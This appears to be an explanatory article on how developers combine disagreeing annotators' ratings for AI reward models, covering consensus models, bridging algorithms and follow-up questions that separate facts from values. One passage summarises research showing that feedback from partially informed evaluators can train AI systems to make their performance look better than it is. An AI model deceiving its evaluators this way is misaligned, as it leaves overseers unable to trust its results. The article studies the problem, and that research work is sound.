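When two answers are equally common, the vote of a rater who is right with probability p has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose two raters are right 90% of the time and three others are right 60% of the time. If the two disagree with the three, their combined weight is 4.39 against 1.22, and the model gives a 96% probability that the two are right. An informed minority can therefore outweigh the majority if its members have shown their skill on other items. But the model estimates raters' skill by comparing their votes with answers it first estimated from everyone's votes, so the majority has to be right about most of those other items.

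Weighting raters helps only if some are more accurate than others. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when a simple majority is the best estimate. If all raters have the same error rate, below one half, whichever of the two answers is true, the majority is optimal as long as each answer is correct on a larger share of items than that rate. With a 30% error rate, for example, no method beats the majority unless one answer is correct on more than 70% of the items.

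### The study of 1,200 claims

People do differ a great deal in practice. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 people each judge the probability of the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Their version of the error-rate model records how often each person's ratings fall into each of five ranges when a claim is true and when it is false. The table shows approximate accuracy with many ratings per claim.

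| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 62% |
| Majority vote | 70% |
| Average probability | 75% |
| Average of the log odds | 77% |
| Average after correcting each person's bias and overconfidence, using 600 known answers | 82% |
| Error-rate model, using no known answers | 83% |

The error-rate model made a little over half as many mistakes as the majority, without using an answer key or asking anyone to predict other people's answers. Correcting everyone's overconfidence by the same amount made no difference, so the gain came from learning about individuals. The model was overconfident because it treats people's mistakes as independent, but people who have read the same things make the same mistakes. About 100 claims with known answers were enough to correct the model's overconfidence.

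This is good evidence that skill carries over from one item to another. But every claim had a correct answer, so the study couldn't show how the model treats differences in values.

### A value group that looks incompetent

Suppose nine annotators say whether they would accept each of eight chatbot replies. Eight annotators reject off-topic replies, but five of them prefer a blunt tone and three prefer a gentle one. The ninth, annotator I, clicks at random.

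| Annotator | 1 Sound | 2 Sound | 3 Off-topic | 4 Off-topic | 5 Blunt | 6 Blunt | 7 Gentle | 8 Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| F, G, H | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| I | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Votes to accept | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The majority agrees with A to E on all eight replies, so the error-rate model treats their answers as correct. F, G and H each match those answers on four of the eight replies, as does rater I. The model therefore treats all four as guessing and gives their votes a weight of ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. It cannot distinguish F, G and H, who rated carefully and have a consistent preference, from rater I, who never read the replies.

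Stinson and colleagues point out that their model reverses the ratings of people who tend to be wrong. If the developer had collected ratings only on replies 5 to 8, the model would have estimated the accuracy of F, G and H as zero, and would even have counted their liking for a gentle reply as evidence against that reply.

### One answer key or two

The anthropologists Romney and Weller and the mathematical psychologist Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986 to study what a community believes when the researcher doesn't know the answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the task to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

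In the basic model, a person with competence D knows the community's answer with probability D and otherwise guesses. If g is their chance of guessing "yes", then

P(yes) = D + (1 − D)g if the key is "yes", and (1 − D)g if the key is "no".

When guesses are evenly split, two people with competences D₁ and D₂ agree on a share m of the items, where

2m − 1 = D₁ × D₂.

The left-hand side is their agreement corrected for chance, which is enough to recover everyone's competence without an answer key. For instance, if three people's corrected agreements are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, their competences must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

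This works only if everyone is drawing on the same answer key, which researchers can check using the eigenvalues of the table of corrected agreements. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement one underlying pattern accounts for. If there is a single key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and by convention researchers look for a ratio of at least 3.

In the example, A to E agree with each other perfectly, and so do F, G and H. Members of different groups agree on half the replies, which is a corrected agreement of zero. Rater I also has a corrected agreement of zero with everyone. The eigenvalues are 5, 3 and 1, and the rest are zero. The ratio of the first two is 1.67, well short of 3, so one answer key isn't enough. In 2012, Anders and Batchelder extended the theory to allow several keys, with each person belonging to one group. Their approach can give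 A to E one key and F, G and H another, which makes everyone except I highly competent by their own group's key.

A researcher who ignored this warning and fitted one key would make the same mistake as the error-rate model. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, estimate competence from the first eigenvector, which here gives F, G and H a score of zero. They caution that a high score means closeness to the majority's pattern of answers and shouldn't be taken as better knowledge. In their study of the World Values Survey, some language models scored higher than the human respondents on several topics, and it would be strange to conclude that the models knew more about those people's values than the people did.

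### When the eigenvalue test misleads

The test can miss a small minority. If two groups agree on half the items, as in the example, and everyone follows their own group's key exactly, the ratio is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller. The test would therefore miss a minority of less than a quarter. Groups of equal size also pass if they agree on more than three-quarters of the items, even when they are completely opposed on the rest. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) ran the test on panels of four simulated people for each of 20 countries, all answering trolley-problem dilemmas. Every panel passed, including one that was not unanimous on a third of the dilemmas.

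It also raises false alarms. McCoy and Prelec calculated the ratio for eight sets of answers to factual questions, and it was below 3 in four of them. Two of those four were about state capitals, and whether Philadelphia or Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania doesn't depend on culture. Some people know more than others, and those who don't know often fall for the same misleading clue.

The consensus model usually did well on these data sets anyway, partly because it had learned that many respondents were inclined to say "yes" and so gave their yes votes less weight. That adjustment wouldn't carry over to other questions. When McCoy and Prelec recoded half the questions so that "yes" became "no", the model's performance on two of the capitals studies and both art studies fell to about chance.

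### The same ratings with different causes

Now suppose replies 5 and 6 recommend taking two medicines together and replies 7 and 8 warn against it. The nine annotators give the same ratings as before. F, G and H might be pharmacists who know that the combination is dangerous, or they might have read a false rumour that it is. Every agreement, error rate and eigenvalue stays the same, so the methods must produce the same conclusions. The table shows whether those conclusions are right.

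| Why F, G and H disagree | Error-rate model: they are guessing | Two-key model: both groups are competent |
|---|---|---|
| They prefer a gentle tone | Wrong, ignores a preference | Right |
| They know of a real danger | Wrong, ignores the experts | Wrong, treats dangerous advice as one valid view |
| They believe a false rumour | Right | Wrong, preserves a mistake |

Extra items therefore separate I, whose disagreements follow no pattern, from F, G and H, whose disagreements do. But they don't show what causes the pattern, because experts often train together and misinformed people often read the same sources, so both can form groups as stable as any group with shared values.

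Items with known answers help to tell the pharmacists from the people who believe the rumour if the items test medical knowledge. F, G and H have spotted two off-topic replies, which shows that they were reading but not whether they know medicine. Stinson and colleagues make the same point about their own model, which gives each person one set of error rates for every topic. A fuller version would estimate reliability for each topic, but it would need many more ratings from each person.

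### Looking for agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes takes a different approach to groups. Users of the social network X write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach known as bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

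μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The last term is the match between the user's viewpoint and the note's, which the computer infers entirely from who rates which notes alike. What remains is iₙ, the note's helpfulness to people in general. X's rule was to display notes with an iₙ of at least 0.40.

In a simple example, three-quarters of raters have a viewpoint of +1, the rest have −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everybody. One note appeals to 95% of the larger camp and 15% of the smaller, so 75% of all raters like it. Solving 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.95 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.15 gives an iₙ of 0.25, so X doesn't display the note. A second note appeals to 72% of each camp. Fewer people like it overall, but its iₙ is 0.42, so X displays it.

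These figures leave out a penalty that keeps the estimates small. The penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint terms, so the computer tends to attribute a rating to viewpoint when either could explain it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty now has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note that would score 0.5 with unlimited ratings therefore needs about 36 real ones to reach 0.40.

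Bridging, applied to the nine annotators' ratings, would score replies 1 and 2 high, 3 and 4 low, and the other four in between. It would overrule neither group, which is sensible if the dispute is about tone, since there is no reason for a note or a default reply to favor the larger group.

In an early survey of Twitter users, those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by an older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the 41% may overstate the effect of the one they chose. A later survey, which included some lower-scoring notes, found a reduction of 26%.

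### Truths that only one side accepts

The algorithm records only that the hidden note in the example divides people, so the note could still be accurate. The larger camp may have read the evidence, while the smaller one hasn't or doesn't believe it.

In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a post with 4.6 million views that implied fraud because a challenger had supposedly received none of 24,000 votes. This was false, and people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes explaining why. Whether the challenger received any votes is a factual question, yet none of the notes won enough agreement across viewpoints, and a shortage of ratings was not to blame.

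*Fact-check?* (2026) found that inaccurate posts were more likely than accurate ones to carry a displayed note in all ten topics it examined, so the system tends to pick the right targets. But few posts had a displayed note in any topic, with shares ranging from 1.9% in sports to 5.1% in technology. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never showed them to users. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that most notes never attract enough ratings, so disagreement isn't the only reason notes go unshown.

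Bridging can also fail in the opposite direction. A mistake that has nothing to do with politics, such as thinking Philadelphia is a state capital, would be equally common in both camps, so a note repeating it could score well and a correction could score badly.

### Is distrust a value or a belief?

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that one viewpoint scale wasn't enough. The first scale appears to separate the political left from the right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

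A second scale can capture disagreement that carries over to new topics. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on both subjects. For COVID notes, adding the second scale reduced the typical prediction error from 0.335 to 0.271, on ratings that run from 0 to 1. One would expect this kind of stable, predictable disagreement from a difference in values, but the test doesn't establish that the scale that carried over is the one they link to trust.

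Yet if the trust interpretation is right, much of the disagreement may be factual. A person who distrusts health agencies may reject a note about vaccine safety because they think it is false, even though they want safe vaccines as much as anyone. Their distrust shapes their beliefs on hundreds of separate questions, so their ratings form a pattern that looks just like one produced by a difference in values.

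Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X displayed 71.5% of those near neutral on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Adding the scale to the model wouldn't get the divisive notes displayed, because their general helpfulness stays low with or without it. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or only one, which would be more lenient. That choice depends partly on whether the second divide is about facts, which the ratings don't show.

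### Grading raters by agreement

The original bridging algorithm checked raters' error rates, dropping those whose early ratings matched a note's provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. Together with a check on people who wrote notes, this check removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, X also made permission to write notes depend on how often a person's ratings matched the final outcome.

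*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. People who were active before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which suggests that raters were adapting and not only that different people had joined. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But if raters do conform, that is more than a fairness problem, because every method in this section depends on a visible pattern in dissenters' ratings.

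Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. They fit the bridging model and give each person a weight of 1/σ², where σ² is the average squared gap between that person's ratings and the model's predictions. Among the nine annotators, F, G and H would keep their influence because their viewpoint predicts their ratings, and annotator I would lose most of his or hers. On real data, the method predicted the following week's ratings with an average error 5.7% lower than the standard model's. This test doesn't measure whether the notes are true, and people who share a false belief can be as predictable as people who share an expertise.

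## What can annotators be asked that separates facts from values?

Patterns across many ratings can show that some annotators consistently disagree with the rest, but not whether they do so because they know something the others don't or because they have different values. To find out, the developer can also ask them. In the medicine example at the start, annotator A rejected a chatbot's advice and B and C accepted it. A few follow-up questions are enough to tell the three annotators apart.

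### Belief, tolerance and a stated fact

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you accept the advice? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is it to cause harm? | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| What is the highest chance of harm you would tolerate? | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Would you accept it if the chance were shown to be 2%? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would you accept it if the chance were shown to be 10%? | No | No | Yes |

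These answers show that A disagrees with B about a fact and with C about a value. Once a pharmacist establishes the true chance of harm, the developer can work out the informed majority decision without asking the annotators anything more.

The last two questions also test the answer about tolerance. Someone who claims to tolerate 5% but would still accept the advice at 10% has misjudged their tolerance or is rating something other than safety. These questions may also be easier to answer, since many people have never put a number on the risk they would accept. They are also more specific than the hiring questionnaire, so someone who says that a chatbot should never answer medical questions may reconsider when asked about one that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor.

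The developer should still treat the replies with some caution. A may count nausea as harm while C counts only a hospital stay, so the developer should ask what each of them meant by harm. People may also adjust their stated beliefs to fit a verdict they reached for other reasons. An annotator who dislikes medical chatbots, for example, might say "10%" to justify a rejection. And an answer about a hypothetical fact is only a prediction of how the person would react to a real one.

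### Asking the same question twice

Some annotators have neither a belief nor a value behind their rating. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when someone without a settled view gives it on the spot. Asking the same question again later can expose non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related.

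Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same thing in two public sets of AI ratings. In PRISM, some annotators had scored an identical exchange more than once. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The team found 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The split between the two categories is a judgment, because the team based it partly on the subject matter.

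The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases where one person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording. But the annotator may not have realised that the second request was dangerous, in which case the rating of 0 would be a factual mistake. Asking the annotator what they thought would happen could have shown which explanation was right.

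Discarding inconsistent annotators can change the results considerably. Annotators in the more consistent half rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent ones flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new classifications were better. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings could be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether such filtering improves reward models.

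Repeat ratings help identify answers that deserve little weight, but they don't separate facts from values. B will accept the medical advice every time because of a stable false belief, and C will do the same because of a stable tolerance for risk. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "kind" will also give consistent ratings.

### Asking people to review their reasons

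In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of statements and write a sentence to justify each label. The task was natural language inference, in which people decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least a month later, the annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

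Annotators read that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", then judged whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One said yes, another said the text contradicted this, and two said it did neither, because the text gave only the lowest price. On review, the first two annotators each rejected their own reasons.

By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (about 15%) were errors. Removing individual labels whose annotators rejected their own reasons raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so a large part of the disagreement did not come from errors.

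The researchers also tried keeping only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators approved. Agreement rose to 0.69, but removing labels that other people rejected was bound to raise it. Peer review is riskier than self-review for an informed minority. If A writes "I have read a warning about this combination", B may be persuaded to withdraw the acceptance. But if A's reason is too technical for the others to follow, they may vote it down. Self-review avoids this danger because only A can withdraw A's label.

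How many errors self-review finds depends partly on how self-critical people are. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own reasons, while the rejection rate barely depended on which pair of statements they were judging. When they judged each other's reasons, some were consistently stricter than others, and certain people tended to accept each other's reasoning. This mutual acceptance could reflect different but equally valid interpretations, but Chew and colleagues warn that it would also appear if specialists agreed with specialists and novices with novices. With only four annotators, it could also be peculiar to these people.

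Almost nothing in this task depended on values, so the study is evidence that review catches errors, but not that it separates beliefs from values. Written reasons can also help separate the two, since a developer can check a claim about a warning but not a statement that adults should decide for themselves. But people don't always know or state their real reasons, and Xu and colleagues conclude that annotators' explanations help put a disagreement in context but don't fully resolve whether it is an error.

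Language models can do some of the checking. In the original study, GPT-4, a model from 2023, read the explanations and ranked the labels by how likely they were to be errors. Of the 100 labels it ranked highest, 46 were real errors, compared with 47 when the researchers ranked labels by the other annotators' approval and about 15 when labels were picked at random. *EVADE* (2025) has language models both generate and validate explanations. A generated explanation can show that a label is defensible, but not what the annotator was thinking.

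### Giving everyone the facts

A developer can tell people a fact and see how they react, instead of asking how they would react. Political scientists have done this with public opinion in deliberative polls, a format that James Fishkin proposed in 1988. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. Changes in their answers may come from the information, the discussion or a wish to fit in, so organisers also need a comparison group that doesn't take part.

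Annotators can do a much smaller version of this. The developer gives a randomly chosen half of them a verified fact before they rate a response. Any difference between the halves, beyond chance, is due to the fact. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which annotators rated texts as less offensive after learning about the dialect or the author's race. This method shows the average effect of a fact but not which annotators it affected.

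To learn about individuals, the developer can ask the same person before and after they read new evidence. It helps to repeat the question about belief as well as the rating. For example, an annotator who, like B, put the chance of harm at 2% might read good evidence that it is 10%.

| Belief afterwards | Rating afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Changes to "reject" | The dissent was factual |
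| 10% | Stays at "accept" | The annotator tolerates more risk |
| 2% | Stays at "accept" | The annotator doesn't trust the evidence |
| 2% | Changes to "reject" | The annotator is trying to please, or is giving way to pressure |

A developer needs the question about belief to distinguish the second row from the third. If some people don't believe a briefing, the disagreement that remains afterward can look like a difference in values. Distrust of health agencies causes the same problem on Community Notes, and here one extra question addresses it.

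Researchers can also estimate informed preferences without informing anyone. They give people a knowledge quiz, then compare the opinions of high and low scorers who are alike in traits such as age, income and education. From these comparisons they predict what each person would think if they knew as much as the best informed. In 1996, Larry Bartels applied this approach to American presidential elections. It needs only one survey, but it assumes that knowledge is the only relevant difference left between the two groups. If nurses reject more medical advice than other annotators do, the method attributes the whole difference to what nurses know, though some of it may come from a professional habit of caution, which is closer to a value.

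### Did anyone have an opinion?

Suppose half of a group prefers a blunt reply and half a gentle one. They may have real preferences, or they may not understand the question and be choosing at random. Chen, Kong and Lu (2021), in *Equal Affection or Random Selection*, tell these cases apart using meta-predictions, which are people's predictions of how others will answer. People with a real preference usually predict that it is more common than people with the opposite preference do, whereas people who choose at random make predictions unrelated to their choices.

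For a question with two choices, their measure is

V = ½ × Σₚ |share choosing "blunt" and predicting p − share choosing "gentle" and predicting p|.

The sum runs over every prediction people could give. For example, 50 of 100 people might prefer blunt replies. Of those 50, 40 predict that 60% of people will prefer blunt replies and 10 predict 40%. Of the other 50, 10 predict 60% for blunt replies and 40 predict 40%. Then V is ½ × (|0.40 − 0.10| + |0.10 − 0.40|) = 0.30. If both halves made the same predictions, V would be zero. Adding another 100 people who choose at random would halve V to 0.15.

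The researchers tested the measure on 15 questions about which of two athletes or comedians people preferred, with more than 600 respondents to each survey. Nobody can say who was right about such a question, but regular viewers should have more definite preferences than others. The measure was higher for the group more familiar with the subject on 13 of the 15 questions. A simpler measure, the vote's distance from 50–50, was higher for that group on eight. Small samples can raise the researchers' measure by chance, but the results held when they compared groups of equal size.

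This is one of the few uses of meta-predictions that researchers have tested on questions without a correct answer. It shows that a group's answers aren't all guesses, but they could reflect either knowledge or taste. On the factual question about Philadelphia, for example, people who said yes also made different predictions from those who said no. The measure doesn't identify which individuals were guessing. It can also miss real preferences. If a famous poll had shown that people are evenly split over blunt replies, everyone would predict 50% and V would be zero.

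### Allowing for what annotators could know

Another approach is to leave the questions alone and change how the reward model interprets the answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula according to how well an annotator's choices are likely to match their true values. A simple adjustment of this type would be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))),

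where β is 1 for a comparison that the annotator can judge well and close to 0 for one they can't. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. The usual formula gives a gap of about 0.4 between the scores. With β at 0.2, the same vote implies a gap of about 2, because a real difference in quality would produce only a slight majority among people who can barely see it. When the researchers tested their own adjustment on feedback that was likely to be unreliable, the resulting models put more value on factual accuracy than existing methods did.

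In the simple version, a positive β never changes which response wins a single comparison. It helps an informed minority only if the developer gives its members a higher β than other annotators, which requires the developer to already know who is well informed about what.

Knowing what annotators believed does not always reveal what they value, either. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. They proved that under certain conditions, training on such feedback can produce systems that make their performance look better than it is. Accounting for what the evaluators could see helps in some cases, but in others their feedback still fits more than one set of values. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* likewise proposes modelling evaluators' beliefs and examines when ambiguity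 remains.

The three annotators' ratings and beliefs about harm are enough to show that A and C have different values. A rejected advice that A believed had a 10% risk of harm, so A must tolerate no more than 10%, while C must tolerate more than 10%. But B accepted the advice believing the risk was 2%, so B's tolerance could be 5%, like A's, or 20%, like C's. To find out, the developer has to ask B or look at how B rated advice that B considered riskier.

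### Splitting the question

Many of these difficulties arise because one rating has to cover several things. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding, for each one, whether annotators should extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise authority. Each dimension would then get its own annotators, instructions and way of combining answers.

| Dimension | Coyne's example | Role of annotators | Who should answer | What to do with disagreement |
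|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Is the dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Look for the right answer |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Record the percentages |
| Style | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | People who know what the designers want | Let the designers decide |
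| Political controversy | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative panel | Settle it by a fair procedure |

An annotator's role depends on what would make an answer correct. Whether a dose is safe doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, while whether a word is offensive depends on how a community reacts to it. Coyne argues that companies may follow their own preferences on style because the product is theirs. The election example is less obvious, since who won is a matter of fact, but the panel decides whether the chatbot should say who won. It would be a mistake to let the same panel vote on who won.

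The wording of a question should match the annotators' role. Annotators can be asked "Which best fits company policy?" when the aim is to capture the designers' view. If their answers are meant to serve as evidence, they should be asked what they think is true, given what they know. For offensiveness, Coyne suggests asking whether most people would be offended, which is in effect asking for a meta-prediction. Whole groups can misjudge what their members think, so it is probably safer to ask a representative sample whether they themselves are offended.

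### One response, four questions

Suppose a user with a cold asks a chatbot whether to take two remedies together. The chatbot cheerfully says yes, makes a joke about men who think a cold will kill them, and adds that the government should make both remedies free. One overall rating of this reply would combine four judgments.

The developer first asks 30 annotators whether taking both remedies is safe, why, and how many others will agree. Six of them (20%) say it is unsafe, while the average prediction for that answer is 8%, so "unsafe" is surprisingly popular. This gives the developer a reason to check the answer but doesn't settle the question. The six explain that both remedies contain paracetamol, so the combined dose is too high. A pharmacist reads the packets and confirms this. If the six had been repeating a false rumour, the pharmacist would have found no paracetamol.

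The developer then tells the other 24 annotators what the pharmacist found, and 20 of them now reject the reply. Of the four who still accept it, two don't believe that the extra paracetamol matters. The other two agree that the combination is risky but think adults can read a packet and decide for themselves. These two disagree with the majority about how protective a chatbot should be. The developer should record this as a value disagreement, which gives no reason to change the factual label.

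The developer shows the joke to a representative sample of users, and 30% find it offensive. That percentage is the result, and meta-predictions could show only whether people underestimate it. The developer also asks some of these users again a few weeks later to see whether their reactions are stable.

The company decides the chatbot's tone, and annotators only need to apply its style guide. A representative panel decides whether the chatbot should offer opinions about public spending. Meta-predictions are better left out of the panel's decision, because members who care about the outcome could use them to influence it.

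The developer still has to combine the four results into one training signal. An unsafe dose should presumably outweigh anything good in the rest of the reply. It is harder to weigh the 30% who dislike the joke against the people who enjoy it. Coyne points out that a single overall rating also depends on weights, though nobody has chosen them, and that a developer can ask which of the three roles should determine the weights.

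### Cost, slant and who decides

All this takes time. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, each annotator spent about 26 hours on labels and explanations and another 15 on the review. With four annotators and 500 items, that is about 20 minutes of combined work per item. Few developers would pay for this on every comparison, since some collect only one label to save money. They could ask the follow-up questions only about disputed items with serious consequences, plus a random sample to estimate how many disputes they miss. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help, but nobody yet knows how little testing is enough.

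Informing annotators gives the developer a chance to steer them. People react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two are the same fact. Choosing which true facts to include can have a bigger effect than the wording, and a company that wants its chatbot to answer medical questions has an obvious interest in which facts annotators see. One safeguard is to have people on both sides of the dispute approve the briefing. Another is to write two versions with opposite emphasis and give each to half the annotators. If the two halves answer differently, the developer has measured the effect of the briefing as well as people's values.

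The hardest objection is that somebody has to decide which questions are factual. Kraus and Kroll offer a partial guide by adding a middle category between things anyone can count and judgments that draw on personal experience. It covers questions that clear instructions can mostly settle, such as what an ambiguous image shows. They also recount how a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked so hard to get its annotators to agree about violence on television that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The detailed instructions produced agreement, but on a definition of violence that few viewers would share. A developer can make "harmful" look like a factual question in the same way, by training annotators to apply a definition that already contains a value judgment they cannot dispute.

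One practical test is to ask people on both sides what evidence would change their minds. If they name the same evidence, as A and B would, the developer can treat the dispute as factual and look for that evidence. If one side says that no evidence is relevant, part of the dispute is probably about values, though that side may be wrong about what would change its mind. The developer still decides which questions are factual, and has an incentive to call a question factual when its own experts would give the answer that suits it. Coyne warns of a related problem, in which a company says it is deferring to experts or the public but keeps control of the outcome. If the developer published the list of questions and the role assigned to each, outsiders could at least object.

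## What happened when these methods were applied to AI systems and their feedback?

Most of the experiments so far involved people answering questions about capitals, science or sport. AI developers could ask annotators to predict each other's ratings, or use language models as the respondents. Researchers have tried the second far more often. Results from models may not carry over to annotators, because models trained on much the same text don't differ from each other in the same ways people do.

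### Predicting who will be offended

The closest work on human feedback concerns offensive comments, not chatbot replies. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked annotators whether YouTube comments offended them and whether the comments would offend people with other political leanings. They call a judgment made on another group's behalf "vicarious offense". The 2,310 comments came from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Twenty annotators in the United States rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. These quotas kept Democrats, who made up 66% of the annotators in a pilot study, from being overrepresented.

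People often mispredicted what the other groups would find offensive. One comment said that Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection should be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to feel the same, but Independents did not. Overall, Republicans' predictions were the least accurate. The groups' own reactions also differed a good deal. Democrats and Independents had the highest agreement, but it was only 0.43 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

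Weerasooriya and colleagues used the predictions to measure how well political groups understand each other, not to decide which comments are really offensive. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, studied the same data with a practical aim, since a developer could recruit fewer Republicans if Independents could reliably predict what offends them. Independents did predict each party's reactions better than the opposing party did. But Republicans agreed with each other more about what would offend other groups than about what offended them personally. Since they were also the least accurate predictors, some of that agreement may come from a shared stereotype. A developer who mistook the agreement for knowledge would replace people's real reactions with that stereotype.

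The surprisingly popular rule can't use these predictions directly, because it needs an expected percentage. If every annotator thinks that 60% of Democrats would find a comment offensive, every annotator will answer "yes, it would offend Democrats", and the average will be 100% instead of 60%. Even with percentages, the result would reflect how well people know each other's views. If Republicans overestimate how many Independents a comment offends, "not offensive" could become surprisingly popular among Independents. That would correct the Republicans' estimate, but it wouldn't show that the comment is harmless.

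Pandita and colleagues say that the truth serum works less well for subjective posts because it requires experts to agree on a single truth. That requirement better describes the surprisingly popular rule, since the serum's payments don't depend on any answer being correct.

A developer could also ask a language model to make the predictions. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) asks a model to estimate how a broad pool of annotators would split over a post, then to say whether a particular group would find it more offensive, less offensive or about the same, without estimating the size of the difference. This method can represent several groups' reactions without treating any of them as the truth.

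A search found no studies that applied the surprisingly popular rule or the truth serum to human preference data containing both factual and value questions, though one may exist. Such a study would need to collect a percentage prediction with every rating, check the factual answers independently, and have the annotators rate again after learning the facts. Without it, nobody knows how often a surprisingly popular rating of a chatbot's reply reflects knowledge rather than taste.

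### Four models review code

Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four language models judge 871 code-review items and compared a plain majority vote with the surprisingly popular rule and several versions of the truth serum. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than the majority vote. A smaller test on 150 questions from three standard benchmarks showed the same pattern.

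The significance tests suggest that the errors behind the one-point gap all went one way. For the surprisingly popular rule, the reported p-value is 0.0078, which is what an exact test gives when two methods differ on eight items and the same method is wrong every time (2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078). Eight items out of 871 is 0.9%, which matches the reported gap. The rule therefore seems to have overturned about eight correct verdicts without correcting any wrong ones.

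The serum did better on calibration, which is how closely a method's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A method that is 95% confident in answers that are right 85% of the time has a calibration error of ten percentage points. Every version of the serum had 21% to 32% less calibration error than majority voting. Liu attributes both results to the serum pulling extreme scores towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but also makes some correct verdicts wrong. Liu suggests using the serum to estimate confidence and majority voting to choose the answer.

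### Why models share mistakes

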